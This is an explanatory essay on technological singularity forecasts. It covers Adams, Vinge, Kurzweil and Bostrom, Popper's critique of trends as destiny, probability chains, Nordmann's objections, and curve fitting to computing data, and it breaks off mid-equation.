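# Singularity forecasts as technological destiny, and what trend evidence can show

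## What singularity forecasts say and where they come from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast, or machines so far surpass human ability, that ordinary expectations about the future fail. In most versions, people build machines more intelligent than themselves, and those machines take over the work of invention. Writers have proposed versions of the idea for more than a century, with dates ranging from 1921 to 2045. Some present the singularity as likely, or as the result if present trends continue, while others present it as inevitable, meaning that it will come whatever people choose to do.

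### Senses of the word

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function's value grows past every finite limit. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the example y = 1/x. As x shrinks towards zero, y passes a thousand, then a million, and eventually any finite number, and at zero 1/x is undefined. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where in theory density becomes infinite.

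A technological singularity in this strict sense would need a growth curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Hyperbolic growth does that because its percentage rate rises with size. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five and the next two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. A quantity that grows exponentially, for example by doubling every ten years, remains finite on every date, however large it becomes.

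Many forecasters use "singularity" loosely, to mean a very sharp rise in growth. Kurzweil describes it as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" and grants that the growth rates remain mathematically finite. In his account, the change looks like a break only to people with today's brains.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. How steeply the rest of technology or the economy would then grow is a separate question.

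"Singularity" can also mean a limit on prediction. Some writers think the future has something like a black hole's event horizon, a surface from behind which no light escapes. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge, a computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, reported that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Kurzweil also compares the singularity to an event horizon, but he says he has found it difficult, though not impossible, to look beyond it.

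These senses overlap in practice, and a single forecast may combine all three. Vinge's uses a growth trend to set the date, an intelligence explosion as the mechanism and a horizon to describe what follows. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) mention nine overlapping theories of the singularity, a count they take from the researcher Anders Sandberg.

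### From coal output to thinking machines

The idea of a law of acceleration is older than the computer. Henry Adams, an American historian, wrote *A Law of Acceleration* in 1904. Using coal as his measure of progress, he estimated that the power the world drew from it had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. An Atlantic steamer in 1905 could have 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He had no such numbers for earlier centuries, so he supposed a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century and, "to save trouble", carried the same ratio back to 1400.

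Adams concluded that the acceleration was as "definite and constant as any law of mechanics" and should not be expected to slow for human convenience. If progress continued at its pace since 1800, he wrote, Americans alive in 2000 would command limitless power. He was less sure how the process would end. The human mind might quickly regain its balance, as an explosive would, or reach its limits of growth, as a vegetable would.

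In a 1909 essay on the "rule of phase", which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams tried to predict when human thought would reach its limit. He divided history into phases of thought, by analogy with ice, water and steam, and made each phase's length in years the square root of the previous one's. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years led to a Mechanical Phase of 300, which Adams ran from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, and then an Ethereal Phase of about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted a hundred years longer, the limit would move to about 2025.

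Adams held that the speed of thought rose as the phases shortened. He gave the Religious Phase an average value of 36, the Mechanical Phase its square, 1,296, and the twentieth century the square of 1,296, or about 1.7 million. On his graph, this rise was practically "a straight line to infinity". He left open what would happen past the limit. Thought might settle into a very long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change of water to vapour.

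The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, in *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memoir, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The remark includes no date or mechanism. Vinge, who quoted it, thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity.

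The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good had no doubt that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

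That argument describes only what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists. Good separately judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

According to Fisher and Severini, a 1983 article by Vinge was the first published statement that a technological singularity was inevitable. Vinge held that the process that would bring it about "cannot yet be predicted" and that this was "not important". Ten years later, he gave a fuller account at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Fisher and Severini find that this account combines three mechanisms: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion and competition.

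Vinge expected accelerating progress to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for several decades. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for about thirty years, always placing the event a few decades ahead, so he gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arrive through AI, through large computer networks that "wake up", through very close links between people and computers, or through biological improvement of the human brain.

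Vinge compared the intelligence explosion to evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intelligence that could run such simulations much faster still would surpass humans as humans surpass animals. It could also create even more intelligent successors in less time. Vinge imagined that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come within the next century.

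Vinge added competition to the argument, which turned his forecast into a claim of inevitability. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and feared it.

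The "if" in that sentence was a real condition, because Vinge also described a world in which the singularity never comes. Philosophers such as John Searle might be right that machines cannot think. Or a single neuron might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. In that world, hardware curves would start to level off in the early 2000s, as designers failed to automate the growing complexity of their work. People would end up with some very powerful machines but no singularity. Vinge also thought people could influence how the singularity happens, if not whether it does. He wrote that humans are the initiators and have the freedom to set the starting conditions.

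### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge relied mainly on the trend in computer hardware. Kurzweil makes the much broader claim that technological evolution as a whole speeds up exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of any evolutionary process uses the more capable methods that the previous stage produced, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself goes up. He calls the result "double" exponential growth.

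Kurzweil argues that a particular method, which he calls a paradigm, improves exponentially until it exhausts its potential and then levels off. Its progress follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. His main example is Moore's law, the observation Gordon Moore of Intel made in the 1970s that the number of transistors engineers can fit on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected this doubling to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide.

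He argues that the growth continues because another paradigm takes over. To show this, he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. They ranged from electromechanical calculators of the kind used in the 1890 United States census, through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, to integrated circuits. Moore's law was therefore the fifth paradigm. Growth across all five was faster than exponential. Speed for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Fisher and Severini describe the pattern as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than those before it.

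Kurzweil then extends the pattern from computing to technology in general. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and infers that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows if we count each whole decade at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then adds 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. By the same method, a century of progress takes 25 calendar years. Kurzweil gave this answer to a Nobel laureate who had said self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away.

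The last extension covers the whole history of the universe. Kurzweil treats technological evolution as a continuation of biological evolution and divides this history into six epochs. In the first four, information is stored in atoms, then in DNA, then in patterns of nerve cells in brains, and then in hardware and software. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its technology, and in the sixth, the merged intelligence spreads until it saturates the matter and energy of the universe. As evidence he plots milestones such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the personal computer, with the time before the present on one axis and the gap to the next milestone on the other. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line, and he finds the same trend in fifteen lists of milestones. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data he used, thinks an S-curve describes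 such histories better.

The singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In 2005 Kurzweil expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He has since repeated two dates many times, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him on both. The first is 2029, when he expects an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". The second is 2045, his date for the singularity, when he expects people who have merged with their machines to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold".

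### Destiny and probability

Kurzweil has described this outcome as a destiny since at least 2001. His essay from that year refers to "the inevitable emergence" of computers that match and then vastly exceed the human brain. The prologue to his 2005 book introduces the singularity as "the destiny of the human-machine civilization". After describing a universe filled with intelligence, he writes: "This is the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe."

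Kurzweil denies that destiny is a premise of his argument. He wrote in 2001 that words like destiny are "observations about the end result, not the basis for these predictions". He bases the predictions on growth curves, which he says economic competition keeps going. Each slightly more intelligent product sells better than the last, as he had seen with speech recognition software at his own company, and firms that fall behind go out of business. To stop the process, he wrote, "We would have to repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". Like Vinge, he bases his claim of inevitability partly on competition between people. He does not treat a good outcome as inevitable, because he expects the singularity to amplify the human ability to destroy as well. In that respect, he thinks that "its full story has not yet been written".

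In a 2009 essay that Fisher and Severini summarise, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who formerly headed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote that a "posthuman" future requires present trends in technological development to continue indefinitely and superintelligence to be technically feasible. He thought both conditions would probably hold, but that nobody could guarantee either in advance. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and used surveys of experts instead. From these he concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century, and that superintelligence might follow soon afterwards.

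Fisher and Severini base their account of the debate on this difference. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists". The "strong" ones, among whom they count Vinge and Kurzweil, regard the change as inevitable, while the "weak" ones, such as Bostrom, regard it as probable. The sceptics divide in a similar way. Some, like Modis, accept long-term technology forecasting but disagree with the singularity forecasters about the curve. Others, like the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

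Some people in the AI industry hold the strong version, including some who avoid the word "singularity". Fisher and Severini count among them Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft AI. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman argues that growth is unstoppable, sometimes because of the nature of technology itself and sometimes because of demand, falling costs and the incentives of the people who build it. Fisher and Severini also include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable".

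In January 2025, Altman posted "near the singularity; unclear which side". In July 2026 he was no longer unsure, and said "we are now in the singularity—this is the moment". He meant steep growth, not a sudden break, since he described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point.

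## Separating the trend from the forecast and from inevitability

Kurzweil's destiny and Altman's "one crazy exponential" both start from growth that people have observed. Getting from that growth to a singularity that nobody can prevent takes several more claims, and each needs its own evidence. Written out as a chain, a singularity forecast looks like this:

1. A quantity, such as the computing speed that a thousand dollars buys, has grown in a certain way.
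2. It will go on growing in that way.
3. Its growth gives machines the abilities that matter, such as the ability to do scientific research.
4. Those abilities bring about a singularity, in a stated sense of the word.
5. No choice or accident can prevent this.

The chain starts with a trend. Adding claims 2 to 4 turns the trend into a forecast, and adding the last claim turns the forecast into a claim of inevitability.

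### What evidence each claim needs

Historical records can show whether a quantity has grown as a forecaster says. Kurzweil's data on 49 calculators and computers are evidence of this kind, and a critic can dispute them by questioning the measure or the choice of machines.

Records of past growth are stronger evidence that a trend occurred than that it will continue, because whether it continues depends on what has been driving it. A forecaster needs to know how near the physical limits are, who will pay for the next improvement, and whether another technology can take over when the present one stops improving.

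Until someone answers those questions, we have only a projection, a statement of what follows if the trend continues. A quantity that doubles every two years will grow about a thousandfold in twenty years if the doubling continues. That statement is true even if the doubling stops next year. A forecaster also says that the doubling will continue, or how likely it is to continue. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century is a projection from a ten-year doubling time. It becomes a forecast when he adds that the doubling will last the century. Readers can easily confuse the two because the number is the same.

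Even steady growth in computing speed may not produce the abilities a forecaster expects. Vinge described a world where people build very powerful computers that never think. The hardware trend up to 1993 would look the same in that world as in one heading for a singularity. To connect computing speed with ability, researchers have to test whether machines get better at real work as they get faster, and by how much.

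The evidence needed to forecast a singularity depends on what the word means. If it means growth that reaches infinity on a definite date, a forecaster needs a hyperbolic curve and a reason to trust that it will hold until then. If it means an intelligence explosion, the forecaster needs evidence that machines speed up the design of better machines enough to keep the process going. If it means a limit on prediction, fast growth is not enough, since people can predict some fast processes very well.

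Evidence for the trend is not evidence that nothing can stop it. A shop that has opened every morning for thirty years will probably open tomorrow, but its record does not show that the owner could not close it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) pointed out in *Singular Simplicity* that the semiconductor industry adopted Moore's law as its road map and spent vast sums on research to keep up with it. The decades of doubling therefore resulted partly from companies' decisions to pay for the next doubling, and they do not show what would have happened if companies had decided otherwise. Supporting the inevitability claim would take evidence about what happens when people try to hold a technology back.

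The claim also rules out accidents. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, recalls how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war in October 1962. A war then could have ended the growth in computing, and no one could have predicted the war from a chart of computing speed.

Kurzweil's wording makes the fifth claim easy to overlook. Horner notes in *Googling the Future* that Kurzweil says the singularity "will" happen, without even a cautionary "may". Horner thinks Kurzweil has mistaken something that may be temporary and local for a general principle, and that such writing devalues people's ability to shape technology.

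### Popper on trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against treating a trend as a destiny. He attacked the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its future course. Marxism was a major target, but he also mentioned "technical progress" as a trend that had encouraged the mistake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper*.

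For Popper, a scientific law is universal, meaning that it describes what happens in every case of a certain kind. To explain or predict a particular event, a scientist combines laws with initial conditions, which are facts about the case at hand. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the example of a thread that breaks when someone hangs two pounds on it. The law is that a thread of this structure breaks under any weight over one pound. The initial conditions are that this thread has that structure and that someone hung two pounds on it.

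A trend only describes one stretch of history, and it lasts as long as the conditions that produce it. Popper's example was Marx's trend towards an accumulation of the means of production, such as factories and machines. He wrote that we should hardly expect that trend to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He called belief in "absolute trends" the "central mistake of historicism". Such trends would depend on no conditions and so would carry people irresistibly in one direction.

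Popper distinguished conditional predictions from unconditional prophecies. A conditional prediction has the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", and most scientific predictions are like this. An unconditional prophecy is simply "Y will take place". Astronomers can make unconditional predictions of eclipses because they know the laws of motion and know that the conditions hold. The solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", so nothing is likely to interfere. Popper thought modern society was plainly not such a system.

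Kurzweil calls his principle a law and names economic competition as a condition for it, but he treats the end of competition as hardly worth considering. Popper thought that anyone relying on a trend should keep trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear, and he called the failure to do so a "poverty of imagination". The trend in computing could disappear if a war destroyed chip factories, investors stopped getting their money back, or chips reached a physical limit that no new technology could get around. Jordan (1963) argued in *Philosophy and Ideology* that forecasts from trends are unreliable because we can never be certain that we have considered all the conditions.

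The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Popper as holding that neither conditional nor unconditional predictions can rest on trends. But Popper also wrote that "explained trends do exist" and that they persist while their conditions persist. By that reasoning, a forecaster can say that a trend will probably last another ten years because its known conditions probably will. The estimate will be rougher than an astronomer's, but the forecaster has stated what it depends on.

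*Predictions* (2009), a post on the social science blog Understanding Society, makes a similar distinction. It defends predictions of limited outcomes that are based on known causes and assign probabilities to a range of possibilities, but rejects any attempt to forecast the total state of a society. By this standard, it is reasonable to forecast chip performance in five years but not to describe civilisation after 2045. Christian Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* also applies Popper to the singularity, and objects to giving such predictions scientific status, not to making them.

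Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge influences history and no society can scientifically predict what it will know in the future. A society that could predict its future knowledge would already have it. This is a good reason to distrust detailed descriptions of life after a singularity, but a weaker objection to forecasts of a single number. A forecaster could expect transistor counts to double every two years without knowing which inventions would make that possible.

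In a 1980 reply mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Hudelson argued that Popper had not shown that laws of social development cannot exist or that we cannot know them. Someone could therefore maintain that accelerating returns are such a law. But Popper held that a proposed law has to pass tests on new cases, and the history of technology on Earth is a single case. He remarked that observing one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

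### Multiplying the probabilities

If a singularity forecast is a matter of probability, the forecaster can estimate it by multiplying the conditional probabilities in the chain of claims. Each is the chance that a claim is true if all the earlier ones are.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.9 chance that the trend is real, a 0.8 chance that it continues if it is real, a 0.7 chance that it produces the relevant abilities if it continues, and a 0.6 chance that those abilities bring about a singularity. The chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.30. A singularity by this route would then be less likely than not, although every step is more likely than not. Even with 0.95 at every step, the overall chance is only 0.81. To be 99 per cent sure of the outcome, one would need to be about 99.75 per cent sure of every step.

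Calling the singularity inevitable means claiming that the product of the four probabilities is 1 and would remain 1 whatever people did.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They divided the outcome into ten steps, giving a 60 per cent chance to inventing suitable algorithms, 40 per cent to finding a way for machines to learn faster than humans, and 16 per cent to getting running costs below $25 an hour. Other steps included making cheap robots, producing enough chips and electricity, and avoiding war, pandemics and depression. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4 per cent.

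AI has changed a great deal since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose their probabilities, but the arithmetic still shows how much small differences in such estimates matter. They admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 0.8 each give 11 per cent, while ten at 0.9 give 35 per cent, and few people can tell by introspection whether they believe something at 0.8 or 0.9.

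In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this way of reasoning usually goes wrong. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 per cent chance, for an overall chance of about 2 per cent. Trump passed the first four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74 per cent.

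Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably failed to make his later probabilities properly conditional. If Trump had already won four stages, Silver's picture of the race was wrong, so the remaining stages should have looked easier. Adjusting for this is hard even for people who know about the problem, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. Yudkowsky adds that people forget alternative routes to an outcome and tend to choose middling probabilities. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

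Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered the first two of these dangers and believed they had avoided them. They described their steps in general terms that would fit many kinds of AI, and they assumed that chip factories and power plants would be built far faster than today in a world close to success. They also assumed higher risks of war and regulation in such a world, so their conditions sometimes made success less likely. Critics can still ask whether they went far enough, because if AI became cheap and highly capable sooner than they expected, many of their other expectations might be wrong too.

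Multiplication itself is still sound, since the formula is a basic rule of probability. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, reported in a discussion of Yudkowsky's post that the top forecasters used the method all the time. Skipping the steps is also risky, because people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman noted in a 1974 passage that Farnam Street quotes. Carlsmith (2022) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that extra premises tend to drive the final probability down, but that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to be true. The chain is most useful for finding the claims that people disagree about, and the exact product deserves less trust.

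### Several routes and known mechanisms

The strongest numerical reply from defenders of singularity forecasts is that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps covers only one route, so the product is a lower bound on the chance of a singularity by any route. Vinge named four routes, including AI. If each had an illustrative 0.3 chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76.

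The combined chance depends heavily on whether the routes are independent, however. Suppose all four routes need computing to keep getting cheaper, which has a 0.5 chance of happening, and each route then has a 0.6 chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 0.3 chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 0.76 to 0.49, and adding more routes could not raise it above 0.5.

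The Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many routes to an event and slightly overrating each can make the event look likely. If the four independent routes each had a 0.2 chance rather than 0.3, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 0.59, not 0.76. Adding the probabilities is a worse error. Four times 0.3 is 1.2, which is impossible for a probability, because the sum counts each case once for every route that succeeds in it.

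Defenders can also reply that a trend with a known mechanism deserves more trust than one known only from data. Popper's account of explained trends supports this reply. So does an example that Bess uses against Kurzweil, the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split two more, so the number of splitting atoms keeps doubling. Because physicists know the cause of this growth, they can predict it with confidence, and they also know that it ends when the reaction uses up its fuel or the explosion blows the fuel apart.

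Kurzweil's two feedback loops are such a mechanism, and if research confirms them, his forecast becomes more probable. But from a mechanism we can also see what the trend depends on. If growth needs investment, it will slow when investment falls, so a better explanation of the trend makes it harder to treat the trend as unconditional.

### Nordmann's criticism

Nordmann's article, from a special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, raises several objections, not all of which apply to the same version of the forecast. He begins by doubting that technological progress has accelerated at all. Born in 1956, he compares his life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years.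 Nordmann thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have made far less difference. Productivity rose sharply after about 1750, but he attributes this to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labour, rather than to technological progress.

If Nordmann is right, there is no general trend to extend, and Kurzweil's forecast loses its main support even as a claim about what is probable. But two lifetimes are weak evidence, and Nordmann accepts that computing power has doubled every 18 to 24 months. A reader commenting below the article had started with the same impression as Nordmann, but then listed dozens of changes since about 1957, including GPS and magnetic resonance imaging. The reader added that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity and isn't necessary for one. That is correct for Good's intelligence explosion, which does not depend on how fast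 technology advanced before it.

Nordmann then accepts the acceleration for the sake of argument but objects to extending it. He writes that engineers in the semiconductor industry never denied that Moore's law would reach physical limits, while believers in the singularity extrapolate it indefinitely. This is a good objection to an unconditional claim, but a weak one to a forecast that the doubling will continue for ten more years, if the forecaster gives reasons and a probability.

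Nordmann's objection to borrowing the curve for other fields is more fundamental. In 2002, people could send 2 bits of information a minute from their brains to a computer, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Some concluded that at this rate the link would be as fast as speech by 2020. That forecast depends on what "at this rate" means. If the speed kept rising by the same amount each year, it would reach about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some 22 letters. If it kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would reach about 1.4 million bits a minute. Nordmann objects that neither calculation accounts for the real obstacle, the great concentration people need to send each bit. To remove it, researchers would have to know much more about how thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

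This objection does weaken the probable version, because it lowers the chance that growth in one quantity produces the ability a forecaster cares about. The size of this effect varies by field. Nordmann's other example is the "lab on a chip", which takes more measurements from a single drop of blood. He says that doctors already have more data than they can use, and that faster analysis will not supply the biological knowledge they lack. Faster chips help AI programs more directly, because the programs run on computers, but someone still has to measure how much ability the extra speed adds.

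Nordmann also complains that talk of the singularity diverts attention from problems that technology is causing now. This argument about priorities would apply whether the singularity were probable or inevitable. Defenders reply that people should prepare for a likely outcome even if it is not certain. Another reader of the article called the singularity speculative but plausible, and wanted people to prepare for it the way they work on nuclear disarmament. The principle is sound, since households insure against fires that will probably never happen. How much preparation is worthwhile depends on the probability, the possible harm, and whether acting early would help. Calling the singularity inevitable would weaken the case for spending money on prevention, because the spending could not succeed.

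## Choosing a measure and fitting a curve

A singularity forecast first claims that a quantity has grown in a certain way. That claim depends on what the forecaster chose to measure and what kind of curve they fitted to the measurements. Changing either choice can change whether the result is a steady rise, a singularity or a plateau.

### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart of milestones in the history of life and technology, which plots each event's age against the time until the next event. About two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first cells with a nucleus, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten. Kurzweil finds a straight line on the chart and argues that it does not depend on his choice of events, because lists from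 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan and others produce it too.

Much of this material came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded a forecasting consultancy. He had gathered 302 events from various lists and grouped them by date into 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges the weaknesses of these data. A Nobel laureate had sent him a list without dates, and he added the dates himself. Another list consisted of his own guesses, and one came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list came with dates for the whole span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

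Modis calculated change from the milestones' dates. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. The change a milestone brings is then a constant divided by the gap that follows it, so a milestone with half the gap counts as twice the change. Nobody measured the change directly, so the values depend entirely on the dates, and therefore on which events people thought worth listing.

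Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, asked in The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit his curves. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber explained how this could happen unintentionally. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years and found a major development near each power of two: modern humans leaving Africa 512 lifetimes before, the bow and arrow 256 before, agriculture 128 before, and so on down to the personal computer at half a lifetime. He then told readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and hoped to see the end of the series, so he might have noticed the patterns he wanted and ignored the rest.

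Schmidhuber also imagined a historian writing in 1525. Printing had reached the West around 1444, Europeans had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge around 1540. He suggested that people's memories and history books may give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they lie, so that the last century gets one chapter and the several centuries before it get another. People in any period would then see important events as more frequent closer to their own time. Kurzweil's historians are all modern, so they may share this bias, and adding more modern historians would not remove it.

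The geometry of the chart makes the problem worse. Any short list with a few events in each tenfold range of age will form a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, because the gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age and, on a short list, is seldom a tiny fraction of it. For example, if a list contains events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, the first three gaps are 400, 200 and 100 years. Each gap is half the age of the event before it, so the points form a straight line.

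Modis raised the same doubt about his own data in an afterthought to his chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people in a thousand years will know what Facebook was. The acceleration may still be real. Kurzweil is surely right that little changed in a typical thousand years fifty thousand years ago. But we can't use a chart of remembered events to separate real acceleration from fading memory, so we can't use it to tell how fast change has accelerated.

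The chart can't supply a date for the singularity either, as Kurzweil himself accepts. After the writer Kevin Kelly cited an extended version of it in an essay criticising him, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. One axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale, which puts the present infinitely far away, so no extension of the line can reach the future. Kurzweil wrote that these charts were meant only to show that acceleration had taken place.

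### The cost of computation

Kurzweil's better evidence is the cost of computation, which he measures in calculations per second per constant (inflation-adjusted) dollar. Because this series has a unit, a sceptic can look up a machine's price and speed and correct the chart. The speed of a calculator from 1910 also does not depend on how well people remember it.

Kurzweil answered Lanier's question with this kind of series in mind. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he said that the trends became clearer as he added more machines, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some device from about 1901 could beat those of 2001 on price and performance. That is a good answer for computers. Even large errors in measuring individual machines also have little effect on the series. Kurzweil puts the improvement since the start of computing in the trillions, and a trillionfold improvement is about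 forty doublings, so misjudging one machine's speed by a factor of two shifts its point by one doubling in forty.

A chart of the best machine on sale each year will differ from a chart of typical machines, and the results also depend on what counts as a calculation. In a later version of Kurzweil's chart, the seven most recent points are all graphics processors from Nvidia. These chips do many simple calculations at once, and they would perform much less well on tasks where each step has to wait for the one before.

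A sound data series for computing is evidence only about computing. The forum post *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* says the book is full of logarithmic plots for memory chips, processors, hard drives and internet hosts. The reviewer thinks Kurzweil picked the examples that suited him, because many technologies have not followed his law and he does not mention them.

Measures of computing speed leave out improvements in software, which can be large. Kurzweil cites a production-planning problem that the mathematician Martin Grötschel used as a benchmark. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988, but by 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. A chart of hardware costs would have left out most of this progress, though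 it would have left out nothing on a problem for which nobody had found a better algorithm.

### Three growth curves

Once forecasters have a data series, they have to fit a curve to it. Three kinds of curve are common in this debate, and each follows from a rule about how fast a quantity grows. Below, N is the quantity, N₀ is its starting value, t is the time since the start, and dN/dt is the rate at which N grows.

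For exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the size:

dN/dt = aN, which gives N = N₀ exp(at)

The constant a is the growth rate, and N doubles every 0.693/a years. The curve never reaches infinity, because exp(at) is finite for every t.

An exponential has no special date. N grows by the same factor in any ten-year period, so every stretch of the curve has the same shape once we adjust the vertical scale. The "knee" of an exponential, where it seems to turn upwards, moves if we redraw the graph with a taller or shorter axis. Kurzweil agrees that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but says that the growth matters more to people at some points than at others. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the network later grew from 10 million to 80 million at the same rate, it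 changed the world. Choosing a date for the knee therefore means judging how much the growth matters to society, which we can't read from the curve. Kurzweil's "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, doesn't reach infinity at any date either.

Logistic growth starts in the same way but slows as it nears a ceiling, K:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/K), which gives N = K / (1 + exp(−a(t − t₀)))

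While N is small compared with K, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, t₀, when N is half of K, then slows as N approaches K. Biologists use this curve for rabbits in a fenced field, and it also describes the spread of a rumour, which travels fastest when half the people have heard it.

For hyperbolic growth, the speed rises more than in proportion to the size:

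dN/dt = aN^(1+e)

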